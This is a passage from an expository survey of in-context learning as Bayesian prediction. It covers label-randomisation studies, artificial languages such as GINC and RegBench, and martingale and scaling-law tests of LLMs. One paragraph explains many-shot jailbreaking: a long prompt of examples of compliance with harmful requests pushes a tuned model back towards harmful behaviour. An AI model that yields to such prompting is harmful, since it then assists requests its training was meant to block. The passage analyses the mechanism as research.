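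An ideal predictor could also have kept its accuracy while losing confidence. Suppose 16 reviews have random labels, eight of them right by chance. These examples fit the ordinary rule and its reverse equally well, so the predictor still favours the ordinary rule because of its higher prior probability. But the predictor may also consider that the labels are random. If the ordinary rule allows 10% errors, the examples are about 3,500 times more likely under random labelling than under that rule. Even if randomly labelled lists are a thousand times rarer in the prior, the predictor's probability for the right answer falls from 90% to 59%. The right answer is still the more likely one, so the predictor's accuracy does not change.

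*In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Rainforth and Gal, 2023) measured models' predicted probabilities as well as their accuracy. It found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn new rules from them, but that examples could not fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

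Reversing every label is a more demanding test than randomising them, because the examples then point clearly to an unfamiliar rule. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues report that small models kept giving the ordinary answers, while large ones, such as the biggest version of PaLM, followed the reversed labels much more often. If the predictor allows for 10% label errors, 16 reversed examples multiply the odds in favour of the reversed rule by 9¹⁶, or about 2 quadrillion, so an ideal predictor would have switched unless its prior practically excluded that rule. The small models' answers alone do not show whether they had such a prior or made poor use of the evidence.

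These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the small effect that Min and colleagues found may not hold for the leading models of 2026. They also randomised or reversed labels regardless of the text, so they did not test the errors that real annotators share. A closer test would use two prompts with the same number of wrong labels, scattered in one and concentrated on sarcastic reviews in the other, and compare the model's label probabilities on new sarcastic reviews.

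## Can artificial languages connect the toy models with real text?

Researchers can't look up the true task behind a web page, but they know the task behind text in an artificial language because they wrote the program that generates it. They can therefore compare a network's predictions with the best possible ones, as they can in regression, or at least check whether the network has found the true structure.

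An artificial language should also share features of text that regression lacks. In regression sequences, inputs and outputs alternate, and the pairs are independent given the weight vector. In text, each word depends on earlier ones, nothing marks where an input ends and an output begins, and a few-shot prompt looks unlike most training documents.

### GINC and its five concepts

Xie and colleagues built GINC to match their theory, in which each document follows one concept. Each hidden state combines an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality. There are ten of each, and a table gives the token for every combination. The entity stays the same at each step with probability at least 0.9, while the property keeps changing, as in a biography. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one property to another.

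The training corpus has 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens, and each document follows one of five equally likely concepts. A prompt joins up to 64 short examples, all from one concept, and the network must predict the last token of one more example. The correct answer is the most probable token under that concept, so a predictor given the concept is always right. The Bayes-optimal forecast is easy to compute because it is a weighted average of the forecasts of five small hidden Markov models.

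Xie and colleagues trained transformers and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the results were as follows:

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

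The LSTM was 11 points more accurate than the largest transformer, although its loss was slightly higher. A low loss on documents therefore does not guarantee good answers to few-shot prompts. Xie and colleagues also conclude that larger transformers can be better at in-context learning even when their loss is no lower. The evidence for this is weaker because the margins of error for the 12-layer and 16-layer networks overlap.

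Accuracy rose with vocabulary size, because more tokens make the hidden state easier to infer. The 4-layer transformer reached 93% with 150 tokens. Xie and colleagues filled the table of tokens at random, so about 83% of its entries share their token with another entry when the vocabulary has 50 tokens, compared with 45% when it has 150. Mistakes on GINC can therefore come from inferring the wrong current hidden state or the wrong concept.

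In-context learning failed in three variants of the experiment. When all the training documents followed one concept, adding examples to the prompt did not help. In-context learning also failed when the network trained on random transitions, even though it saw every possible pair of successive tokens. A network trained on the usual five concepts could not handle prompts from five new ones. A Bayesian predictor would fail there too, because its prior gives the new concepts zero probability. But five is a very small number of training tasks, and the regression transformers of Raventós and colleagues also failed on new tasks when they had trained on only a few.

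Xie and colleagues used real text to test one prediction of their theory, that longer examples supply more evidence about the concept even if the query is short. They gave GPT-3 five examples from LAMBADA, and its accuracy on short passages rose from 69.8% with short examples to 70.7% with examples about twice as long. Repeating the five short examples, which made the prompt equally long, gave 69.6%. The gain from longer examples is in the predicted direction but is less than one percentage point.

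### Documents written by small programs

GINC's concepts form a short list, so it cannot be used to test whether networks combine familiar operations into new tasks. Hahn and Goyal, whose theorem bounds an ideal predictor's errors by the length of a task's description in a grammar, built a language to test this. It describes a world of 30 objects and 10 functions. Each function maps every object to one object, as "capital" maps a country to a city, but Hahn and Goyal chose the mappings at random.

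A short random program, called a document script, generates each document. Scripts can loop over ten random objects, introduce a new object related to an earlier one by some function, write out an object, and choose between actions with an if-then-else instruction. For example, a script could loop over ten objects and write each one followed by its value under the third function.

Hahn and Goyal compared this corpus with three less compositional ones, each with 500 million tokens about the same world:

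- The prompt corpus lists objects with their values under one function, in the format of a few-shot prompt.
- The five-model corpus follows GINC and uses a mixture of five hidden Markov models.
- The new-model corpus draws a new hidden Markov model for every document.

They trained transformers with up to 85 million parameters on each corpus and tested them on prompts with up to 14 examples. The simplest task was to give the value of a function. In a harder task, called "missing link", the prompt gives two objects, one of which is reached from the other by applying two functions in turn, and the answer is the object in between. Other tasks required applying two functions without showing the intermediate object, or deciding which of two functions connects a pair. The separator between examples was an ordinary object chosen at random, so the network had to infer each prompt's format.

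Networks trained on the five-model corpus showed no in-context learning on these tasks. Those trained on the prompt corpus learned only to evaluate functions. Networks trained with a new model for each document did better than chance on tasks such as missing link, but not on pair classification or hidden intermediate steps. Only networks trained on the script corpus beat chance on every group of tasks, and their scores on the simplest ones were nearly perfect.

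The failure of the prompt corpus matters for the regression experiments because every training sequence in them also has the format of a test prompt. Training on that format easily produces learning from examples, but with the prompt corpus this ability did not extend to prompts of a different form.

Some scripts happen to produce text that looks like a test prompt. To check whether the networks relied on such text, Hahn and Goyal removed every document containing a valid prompt with at least four examples. These documents made up less than 0.02% of the corpus. They then retrained a network with 21 million parameters, and its scores across tasks closely tracked those of the original.

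They also removed features of the script language one at a time. In-context learning disappeared without loops, or without the instruction that introduces related objects. Removing the if-then-else instruction had no noticeable effect, even on tasks whose definitions contain an "or".

The trained network seems to find the repeated structure. One attention head in its top layer attended mostly to earlier tokens that the same line of the script had generated. These tokens resemble the parallel structures that Chen and colleagues found in web text. When Hahn and Goyal restricted the top-layer heads to such positions, the network's loss fell.

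### Sudden abilities and new combinations

During training on scripts, accuracy on many tasks stayed at chance for a long time, then rose steeply and levelled off, while the loss fell smoothly. Accuracy can exaggerate such jumps because it counts only the top answer, and the right answer may gain probability for a long time before it becomes the most likely one.

But the network's internals also changed quickly. A regular attention pattern appeared after about 64 million tokens, and high accuracy on one task followed between 128 and 256 million. At about 70 million tokens, the functions connecting neighbouring objects became much easier to read from the activations. Increasing the network's size helped little on simple tasks but a lot on tasks with long logical definitions.

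Two further results agree with the theorem. Tasks became harder when Hahn and Goyal increased the number of functions to 20 or 30, but not when they increased the number of objects from 30 to as many as 300. Adding objects even improved accuracy on tasks such as missing link.

To test recombination, Hahn and Goyal chose two functions that never appeared in the same script. Networks could still solve most tasks that required both, with a significant drop only on some of the most complex ones. But even the largest network failed to apply one of the two functions to the result of the other when the prompt showed only inputs and final answers, whereas even the smallest succeeded when the prompt also showed the intermediate object before the answer.

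The two functions were not completely separate. Hahn and Goyal joined documents and cut the text into 64-token windows without regard to document boundaries. A training window that spanned two neighbouring documents could therefore contain both functions, although no document used them for a common purpose.

Hahn and Goyal also point out that their scripts repeat a lot of structure within a document, whereas natural language repeats much of its structure across documents. English pages share a grammar and a vocabulary, which a network can store in its weights. The script corpus has no such shared conventions, so predicting its text depends more on inferring structure from the context. In-context learning may therefore appear more easily there than on ordinary text of the same length.

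### RegBench and its random automata

Every training document in Hahn and Goyal's corpus describes the same world, but *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a new language for each sequence. Its dataset, RegBench, uses finite automata, which are machines that move between states and write a symbol at each move. In one state, an automaton might allow "n", which leads to a second state, or "h", which leads to a third. All symbols allowed in a state are equally likely, and any others are illegal there.

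Akyürek and colleagues make each language by randomly drawing the number of states (4 to 12), an alphabet (4 to 18 symbols) and the moves from each state (1 to 4). A sequence contains 10 to 20 strings from one language and has about 382 symbols on average. The test languages are all new.

The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over every language that the procedure can produce. With eight states, two moves from each and a fixed alphabet of ten symbols, there are already about 10²⁶ possible automata, counting different numberings of the states separately. Akyürek and colleagues say that no efficient general algorithm is known for computing this average.

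They instead compared ten kinds of network with two classical methods. One counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last few symbols, as an n-gram model does. The other, the Baum–Welch algorithm, tries to reconstruct the automaton from the strings seen so far. Transformers clearly outperformed the other networks, most of which did worse than both classical methods unless trained on a very large amount of data. No single-layer network learned the task.

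Akyürek and colleagues then measured the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the forecasts of a 12-layer transformer and those of other predictors. Over the first 100 symbols, the average distances were as follows:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| A small network that sees only n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| Counts based on the last two symbols | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
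| The true automaton | 0.36 |

The transformer thus behaved more like an n-gram model than like a program that reconstructs the automaton. In another transformer, which had eight layers with one attention head each, the fifth layer's head searched for earlier matches to the last two symbols. It did not seem to single out positions where the automaton had been in the same state. However, Akyürek and colleagues could tell from the activations whether two positions shared a state, more accurately for transformers than for other networks.

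Researchers cannot yet tell how far the transformer is from the optimum, because they know the true structure but, unlike in regression, have no optimal forecast to compare with. Even an ideal predictor could not identify the language with certainty from fewer than 100 symbols, so the transformer's distance of 0.36 from the true automaton is not in itself an error. With so little evidence, the ideal predictor's forecasts might even resemble smoothed n-gram counts.

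Other researchers have adapted the dataset. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trains on a fixed list of 100 automata, which makes the prior a finite task mixture again. It also includes tests in which 4 of 32 labels are random or 4 of 32 examples come from another automaton.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses RegBench to compare ways of building a transformer. One network gained layers during training, and another reached a depth of twelve layers by repeating two. Both adapted to new languages better than an ordinary 12-layer transformer. Their advantage appeared after about 15 symbols of the first string and was largest around the fourth string.

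### A family small enough to average over

Elmoznino and colleagues built a language whose tasks share parts. Each task is a hidden Markov model with 20 hidden states and 50 symbols. It uses one of four cycles through all the states, with a particular direction and speed, plus some shorter cycles. It also combines predefined tables that determine which symbols the states produce. They trained networks on 60,000 of these tasks and tested them on 13,728 others, each a new combination of parts seen in training.

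Their description gives 12,228 models, but its figures of 512 transition tables and 24 symbol tables multiply to 12,288, and the training and test combinations add up to 73,728. Even 73,728 combinations are few enough for an exact Bayesian average. Updating one model takes about 20 × 20 = 400 multiplications per symbol, so updating all of them would take about 30 million, which an ordinary computer can handle. By the prior-mass bound, if all 73,728 combinations are equally likely, not knowing the task adds at most 11.2 nats to an ideal predictor's total log loss.

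The four languages compare as follows:

| Language | Tasks | Do training sequences look like test prompts? | Can researchers compute the optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINC | A list of five | No | Yes |
| Hahn and Goyal's scripts | Open-ended combinations | Very rarely | Only by summing over all scripts |
| RegBench | Random automata, too many to list | Yes | No efficient method known |
| Elmoznino and colleagues' models | Thousands of combinations of shared parts | Yes | Yes |

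None of them has both open-ended tasks and an optimum that can be computed. An exact Bayesian average is practical for a short list of tasks or for special families such as Gaussian regression, but usually not for an open-ended set of programs. The scripts come closest to real text, both in their tasks and in how little their documents resemble prompts, but they are the hardest to compare with an ideal predictor.

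### Which network is best depends on the language

LSTMs did better than transformers on GINC but worse on RegBench. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, did better than a standard transformer on the language of Elmoznino and colleagues. Yet all three languages come from closely related processes, since Akyürek and colleagues note that each automaton in RegBench is equivalent to a hidden Markov model.

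The task prior probably explains the difference. In GINC, a network can store all five concepts in its weights and then only has to keep track of the hidden state, which suits recurrent networks. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. In RegBench, the rules are new in every sequence, so it helps to search the context for earlier matches, as attention does. The tasks of Elmoznino and colleagues are new combinations of parts that a network can store. The experiments also differed in network size and amount of training data, so this explanation is uncertain.

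Small changes in an artificial language can therefore reverse a conclusion about architectures. To draw conclusions about real text from one of these languages, a researcher has to argue that the language resembles real text in the relevant respect.

### From artificial languages to text

One test of the resemblance is whether something learned from an artificial language also helps with text. In RegBench, Akyürek and colleagues found an attention pattern that looks up earlier matches to the last few symbols. They built this pattern into several kinds of network by hand, which lowered the perplexity of 340-million-parameter models on SlimPajama, a public text corpus, by up to 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats per token.

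A more direct test is to train a network on the artificial language first and then on text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) did this with LSTMs in *Learning Music Helps You Read*. Training on music or computer code improved the networks' later predictions of human language, although the music and code shared no vocabulary with the text. They also tried two artificial languages made of matching pairs of symbols, one in which the pairs nested like brackets and one in which they did not. Both gave the same substantial improvement.

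In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with one billion parameters on a formal language and then on about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. It reached the same loss as a model trained only on text while using 33% fewer tokens in total, and it did better on tests of grammar. Formal languages with nested dependencies helped more than others. Attention heads that formed during the first stage remained important for grammar after training on text.

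A saving of one third is large, but it was measured on a small amount of text. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, nearly 500 times as much. A head start could matter less when a model has plenty of opportunity to learn the same skills from the text itself.

These gains support the idea that certain skills, such as looking up an earlier match or remembering which brackets are still open, are useful for text. They are weak evidence that text comes from a similar process. In Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's experiments, two languages with different structures helped equally, so the benefit could not show which was closer to human language. Looking up earlier matches also helps with any text that repeats names and phrases, whether or not its documents share a common task.

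Bracket languages are even less informative about task priors. A bracket language has one fixed set of rules, so it counts as a single task here. A network trained on it can learn to use distant context, but it doesn't need to learn to infer which of several tasks is present.

Researchers could use RegBench to separate these two skills. They could train one network on a new automaton for every sequence and another on the same 100 automata throughout, then train both on the same text. If the first network later learned better from examples, the variety of tasks would be the likely cause, because the sequences would otherwise be of the same kind.

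Even a clear benefit would not show how common any task is on the web. A training prior can be useful without resembling the true one, as with the universal priors of Cannella and colleagues. A network could learn to adapt to many kinds of tasks from an artificial language whose task frequencies are nothing like those of real text.

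## Do language models behave as if they held a prior over tasks?

The task prior behind the web text used to train GPT-4 or Llama is unknown, unlike the prior of an artificial language, so nobody can compute the optimal forecasts to compare those models with. But some consequences of Bayesian prediction hold for a class of priors, and researchers can test a trained model for them without access to its training data.

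### Predictions that hold for any prior over coins

The tests need exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. Flips of one coin are exchangeable, unlike the words of a sentence. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to a mixture of tasks, each of which draws the observations independently from one fixed distribution. A model that treats coin flips as exchangeable therefore predicts as if it had a prior over coins.

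Exchangeability implies the martingale property: given the data so far, the forecast for the next observation equals the forecast for any later one. Take the two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. After one head, the forecast of heads is 0.68. Now let the predictor generate the next flip itself and add it to the context. With probability 0.68 the flip is heads and the forecast rises to 0.765, and with probability 0.32 it is tails and the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is still

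0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68

A generated flip contains no new evidence about the coin, so it should not move the forecast on average.

If a language model behaves as if it held a prior over tasks, its uncertainty about the task should also shrink as it is given more examples. When a model predicts heads with probability 0.7, its distribution over the coin's bias may be concentrated near 0.7 or split between 0.5 and 0.9. Long series of generated flips can distinguish these cases, because the share of heads will be about 70% in every series in the first case and will vary a lot between series in the second. If the length of the series grows in proportion to the number of observed examples, n, this variation should shrink like 1/√n under almost any reasonable prior. Five times as many examples should therefore cut it by a factor of about 2.2.

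### The tests of 2024

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned these predictions into three tests. They first prove that the martingale property holds exactly when

E[(g(Zⱼ₊ₖ) − g(Zⱼ₊₁)) · h(Zₙ₊₁…Zⱼ)] = 0

for all functions g and h and all positions. Here Z₁…Zₙ are the observed data, the later Zs are generated, and E averages over many generated series.

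Nobody can check every pair of functions, so the paper uses simple ones. Setting h to 1 gives a test for drift, which compares the first half of each series with the second half. Setting g(z) = z and h to the latest generated value gives a test for dependence, which would detect a model that tends to repeat its last flip. The third test estimates the task parameter from each series and measures the spread of the middle half of the estimates.

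Falck and colleagues used data from coins with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads, from normal distributions with mean −1, 0 or 1 and variance 1, and from invented patient records written in words. In the records, the chance of a disease was 0.3 for patients without fever and 0.7 for patients with fever. The prompts stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed. For each coin or normal distribution, they generated 200 series, shuffling the observed data each time. They counted a result as a failure if it lay outside the 95% interval for a Bayesian model with a broad prior.

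They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. These are the main results for drift and dependence:

| Data | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 | Most models pass, but GPT-4 fails for two of the three coins |
| 50 coin flips | 100 | Failures become more frequent |
| 100 coin flips | 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral drift steadily towards 1 |
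| 100 Gaussian values, mean −1 | 50 | All tested models except GPT-3.5 clearly fail |
| Patient records | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail |

GPT-3.5 passed the Gaussian test, but not because it behaved like a Bayesian predictor. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian predictor's samples should vary slightly more than that because the mean is also uncertain. GPT-3.5's samples had a variance of 0.71.

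As examples accumulated, the spread that measures uncertainty shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few examples. A strong prior near the true bias could explain that overconfidence, but not why GPT-3.5's spread was larger than the Bayesian model's with many examples, since such a prior would have kept the spread small.

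The two instruction-tuned models, which had been further trained to follow users' requests, generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences brought it closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some checks. Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

### Newer models

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a related test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, using multiple-choice questions instead of coins. The model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. In one example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift.

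Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. When Llama began without the five starting answers, the stable state was also less accurate than answering once. Its generated series gave the right answer to 50% of the questions in a commonsense benchmark, compared with 78% when the model answered each question once. Unlike these stable series, Falck's coin series drifted more the longer they ran.

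Two other papers returned to coins but gave the models real flips instead of generated ones. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models start from biased priors and tend to disregard a stated coin bias, but then update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *BayesBench* (2026), however, models given 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

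*BayesBench* asked models to predict the next flip, which may explain some of the overconfidence in larger models. If a coin has a 75% chance of heads, the best single guess is always heads. A model rewarded for correct answers in post-training could put nearly all its probability on heads, and that probability would then reflect its choice of answer rather than an estimate of the coin's bias.

None of these papers repeats the full set of 2024 tests on the leading models of 2026. Those models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which requires a different check. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes fitting a line that predicts the change in a model's belief during reasoning from its initial belief. Under the martingale property the slope is zero, because the initial belief alone should not predict which way the belief will move.

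### What a violation costs

A model can fail these tests and still predict well. Suppose a predictor uses an exact Bayesian rule for coins, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), but always adds 0.02 to the result. After 35 heads in 50 flips, it gives heads a probability of 0.712 instead of 0.692. On real flips, this error raises the expected log loss by about 0.001 nats per flip. But if the predictor generates the next flips itself and updates on them, each flip is slightly too likely to be heads, and the extra heads raise later forecasts. The average forecast reaches 0.73 after 100 generated flips and 0.77 after 1,000.

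Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure this kind of cost for changes in the order of examples. If a Bayesian forecast doesn't depend on order, the average extra loss from using one arbitrary order splits exactly into two parts:

extra loss = loss of the forecast averaged over orders + cost of using a single order

Both parts are at least zero, and the second vanishes only if order makes no difference to the model's forecast.

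Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had only slightly higher loss than a Bayesian predictor. After 256 binary symbols, the difference was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol, respectively, including a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaging the 7-billion-parameter model's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by only 0.002 nats. Averaging lowered the loss more, by 0.10 nats per token, when the prompt held separate pieces of evidence for a factual question.

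Chlon and colleagues point out that a Bayesian forecast and the raw frequency are almost the same after 256 symbols. Short contexts are more informative. With four possible symbols and only four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies, mainly because raw frequencies give unseen symbols almost no probability. But the comparison could barely distinguish adding one half to each count from adding one, which corresponds to a different prior. The models smooth their counts as a Bayesian predictor would, but many priors are consistent with these results.

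### Fitting a prior to a learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to recover the prior from the way a model's accuracy grows with the number of examples. Let ρₘ be the prior probability of task m and Pₘ the probability that task m gives to a correct example. If every example provides the same evidence, the posterior predictive after n examples is

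p = Σₘ ρₘ · Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σₘ ρₘ · Pₘ^(Kn)

K is an efficiency factor that lets one example count for more or less than one Bayesian update. Suppose K is 1, the right task has a prior probability of 0.01, and correct examples have a probability of 0.8 under the right task and 0.2 under every other task. The model's probability for the correct answer then starts at 0.21 and rises to 0.44 after three examples and 0.75 after five.

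The formula did well on GINC, whose five tasks are equally likely. Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on GINC and recovered noisy but roughly equal priors. When they fitted the formula to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, its relative error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and more for two other formulas.

The Bayesian formula lost its advantage on real tasks. Across seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, while the average errors of the three alternative formulas ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say that the fits are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it, because curves with no Bayesian motivation fit equally well.

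The fitted parameters still suggest what post-training changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the estimated prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the posterior still rose towards 1 when the prompt contained enough examples of it. This matches many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. In the GINC networks, fine-tuning on one favoured task shifted the prior abruptly once there was enough data, but preference training, which rewards one output over another, also made the networks' predictions worse within the tasks, including the favoured one.

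### Hidden Markov sequences

Data with more structure than coin flips provides stronger evidence that language models predict well. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models, without further training, on sequences from hidden Markov models in 234 settings, with 2 to 64 hidden states and up to 2,048 symbols of context. The language models' accuracy approached that of the Viterbi algorithm, which was given the true parameters and finds the most likely path of hidden states. In a representative setting, Qwen2.5 7B also learned faster and more reliably than the Baum–Welch algorithm and n-gram counts, which also learned from the sequence alone.

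The models did well when the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden state soon stopped depending on the distant past. When the sequences were very random and old states continued to influence later ones, accuracy rose slowly or never reached the accuracy of the Viterbi algorithm.

Dai and colleagues found the same contrast in animal behaviour. Given more than 1,000 of a mouse's earlier trials, a language model predicted the animal's next choice with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model neuroscientists built for the task. For rats that had to keep learning which side was more likely to give a reward, the language model's predictions improved little with longer contexts and were much worse than those of a specialised program.

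The best forecast of the next symbol averages over all possible hidden states, while Viterbi commits to one path, so Viterbi is not quite the optimum that the paper takes it for. When the hidden state soon depends little on its earlier values, a predictor that knows the true parameters and uses only the last few symbols also comes close to Viterbi. High accuracy in those settings therefore does not require tracking the hidden state over long stretches.

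Accuracy after 2,048 symbols is also weak evidence about the prior, because by then the data outweigh almost any prior that allows hidden Markov models of the right size. The better evidence is in the first few dozen symbols, where different priors still lead to different forecasts.

### Which failures count against a task prior

The results are compatible, since a model can have near-optimal accuracy and still have small biases that accumulate when it conditions on its own output. They also test different claims. Any distribution over sequences is trivially a mixture of tasks, so no failed test can rule out every task prior. Falck's tests reject the narrower claim that models perform exact inference over tasks in which the observations are independent draws.

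Even an exact Bayesian predictor fails those tests if its prior includes other kinds of task. Suppose that before each flip there is a 1% chance that someone swaps the coin for a new one, equally likely to favour heads or tails. If the forecast for the next flip is 0.8, the forecast for the flip 50 places later is 0.68, so the predictor's own samples drift towards one half. The hidden Markov concepts of Xie and colleagues also produce data in which order matters. Falck's prompts stated that the flips were independent, which rules out such tasks, but a model that gives little weight to a stated bias may also give little weight to this statement.

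Pretraining gives a model little reason to ignore order, because order nearly always matters in text. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers only on independent coin flips, the variance of the forecasts across shuffles of the flips was at most about 0.000001. For the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it was 0.005, although on a different set of prompts. Restarting the position numbers at every example cut Qwen's variance by a factor of 21, but the same change raised the loss by 0.54 nats in a task where the first example mattered most. A network trained on both ordered and unordered data has to infer from the context whether order matters, so it will probably be somewhat sensitive to order. Exact inference would be surprising anyway, since small transformers departed from dMMSE even on regression tasks.

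The uncertainty results are harder to explain away, because GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few examples and underconfident with many, and no single regular prior over fixed coins produces both errors. This is evidence against the simplest task prior for GPT-3.5, but weaker evidence about pretraining. The KL argument applies to a network trained on log loss, and instruction tuning optimises something else, so a tuned model's output probabilities need not be a posterior predictive even if the pretrained model's were.

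A Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior would make a biased first forecast for a coin or perform poorly on rare tasks, so these failures do not rule out a task prior. Staying accurate when the example labels are random is consistent with a strong prior for familiar tasks. The explanation is much weaker if researchers need a new prior for every prompt. Falck and colleagues tested for this by replacing 0 and 1 with random words such as "hedgehog" and "tiger", and saw no important difference in the models' behaviour.

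### What an inferred prior could predict

An inferred prior is useful if it predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to. Arora's formula allows a precise test of this for post-training. In the case above, the right task has a prior probability of 0.01 and each example multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become even after 3.3 examples. If fine-tuning lowers the prior to 0.001 and changes nothing else, reaching even odds should take 5.0 examples, and the whole curve should shift right by 1.7 examples without changing shape. A flatter curve, or one that levels off lower, would mean that fine-tuning had also changed how well the model knows the task or learns from examples.

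The same approach works for ambiguous prompts. Researchers could estimate the model's prior odds between two rules from examples that fit both, then predict how many examples that fit only one rule will reverse its answer. They could also estimate its prior over coins from contexts of up to ten flips, then predict both its forecasts after 50 flips and the spread of the series it generates. A power law fitted to accuracy does not predict that spread, so this test could distinguish the Bayesian account from curves that fit the accuracy equally well.
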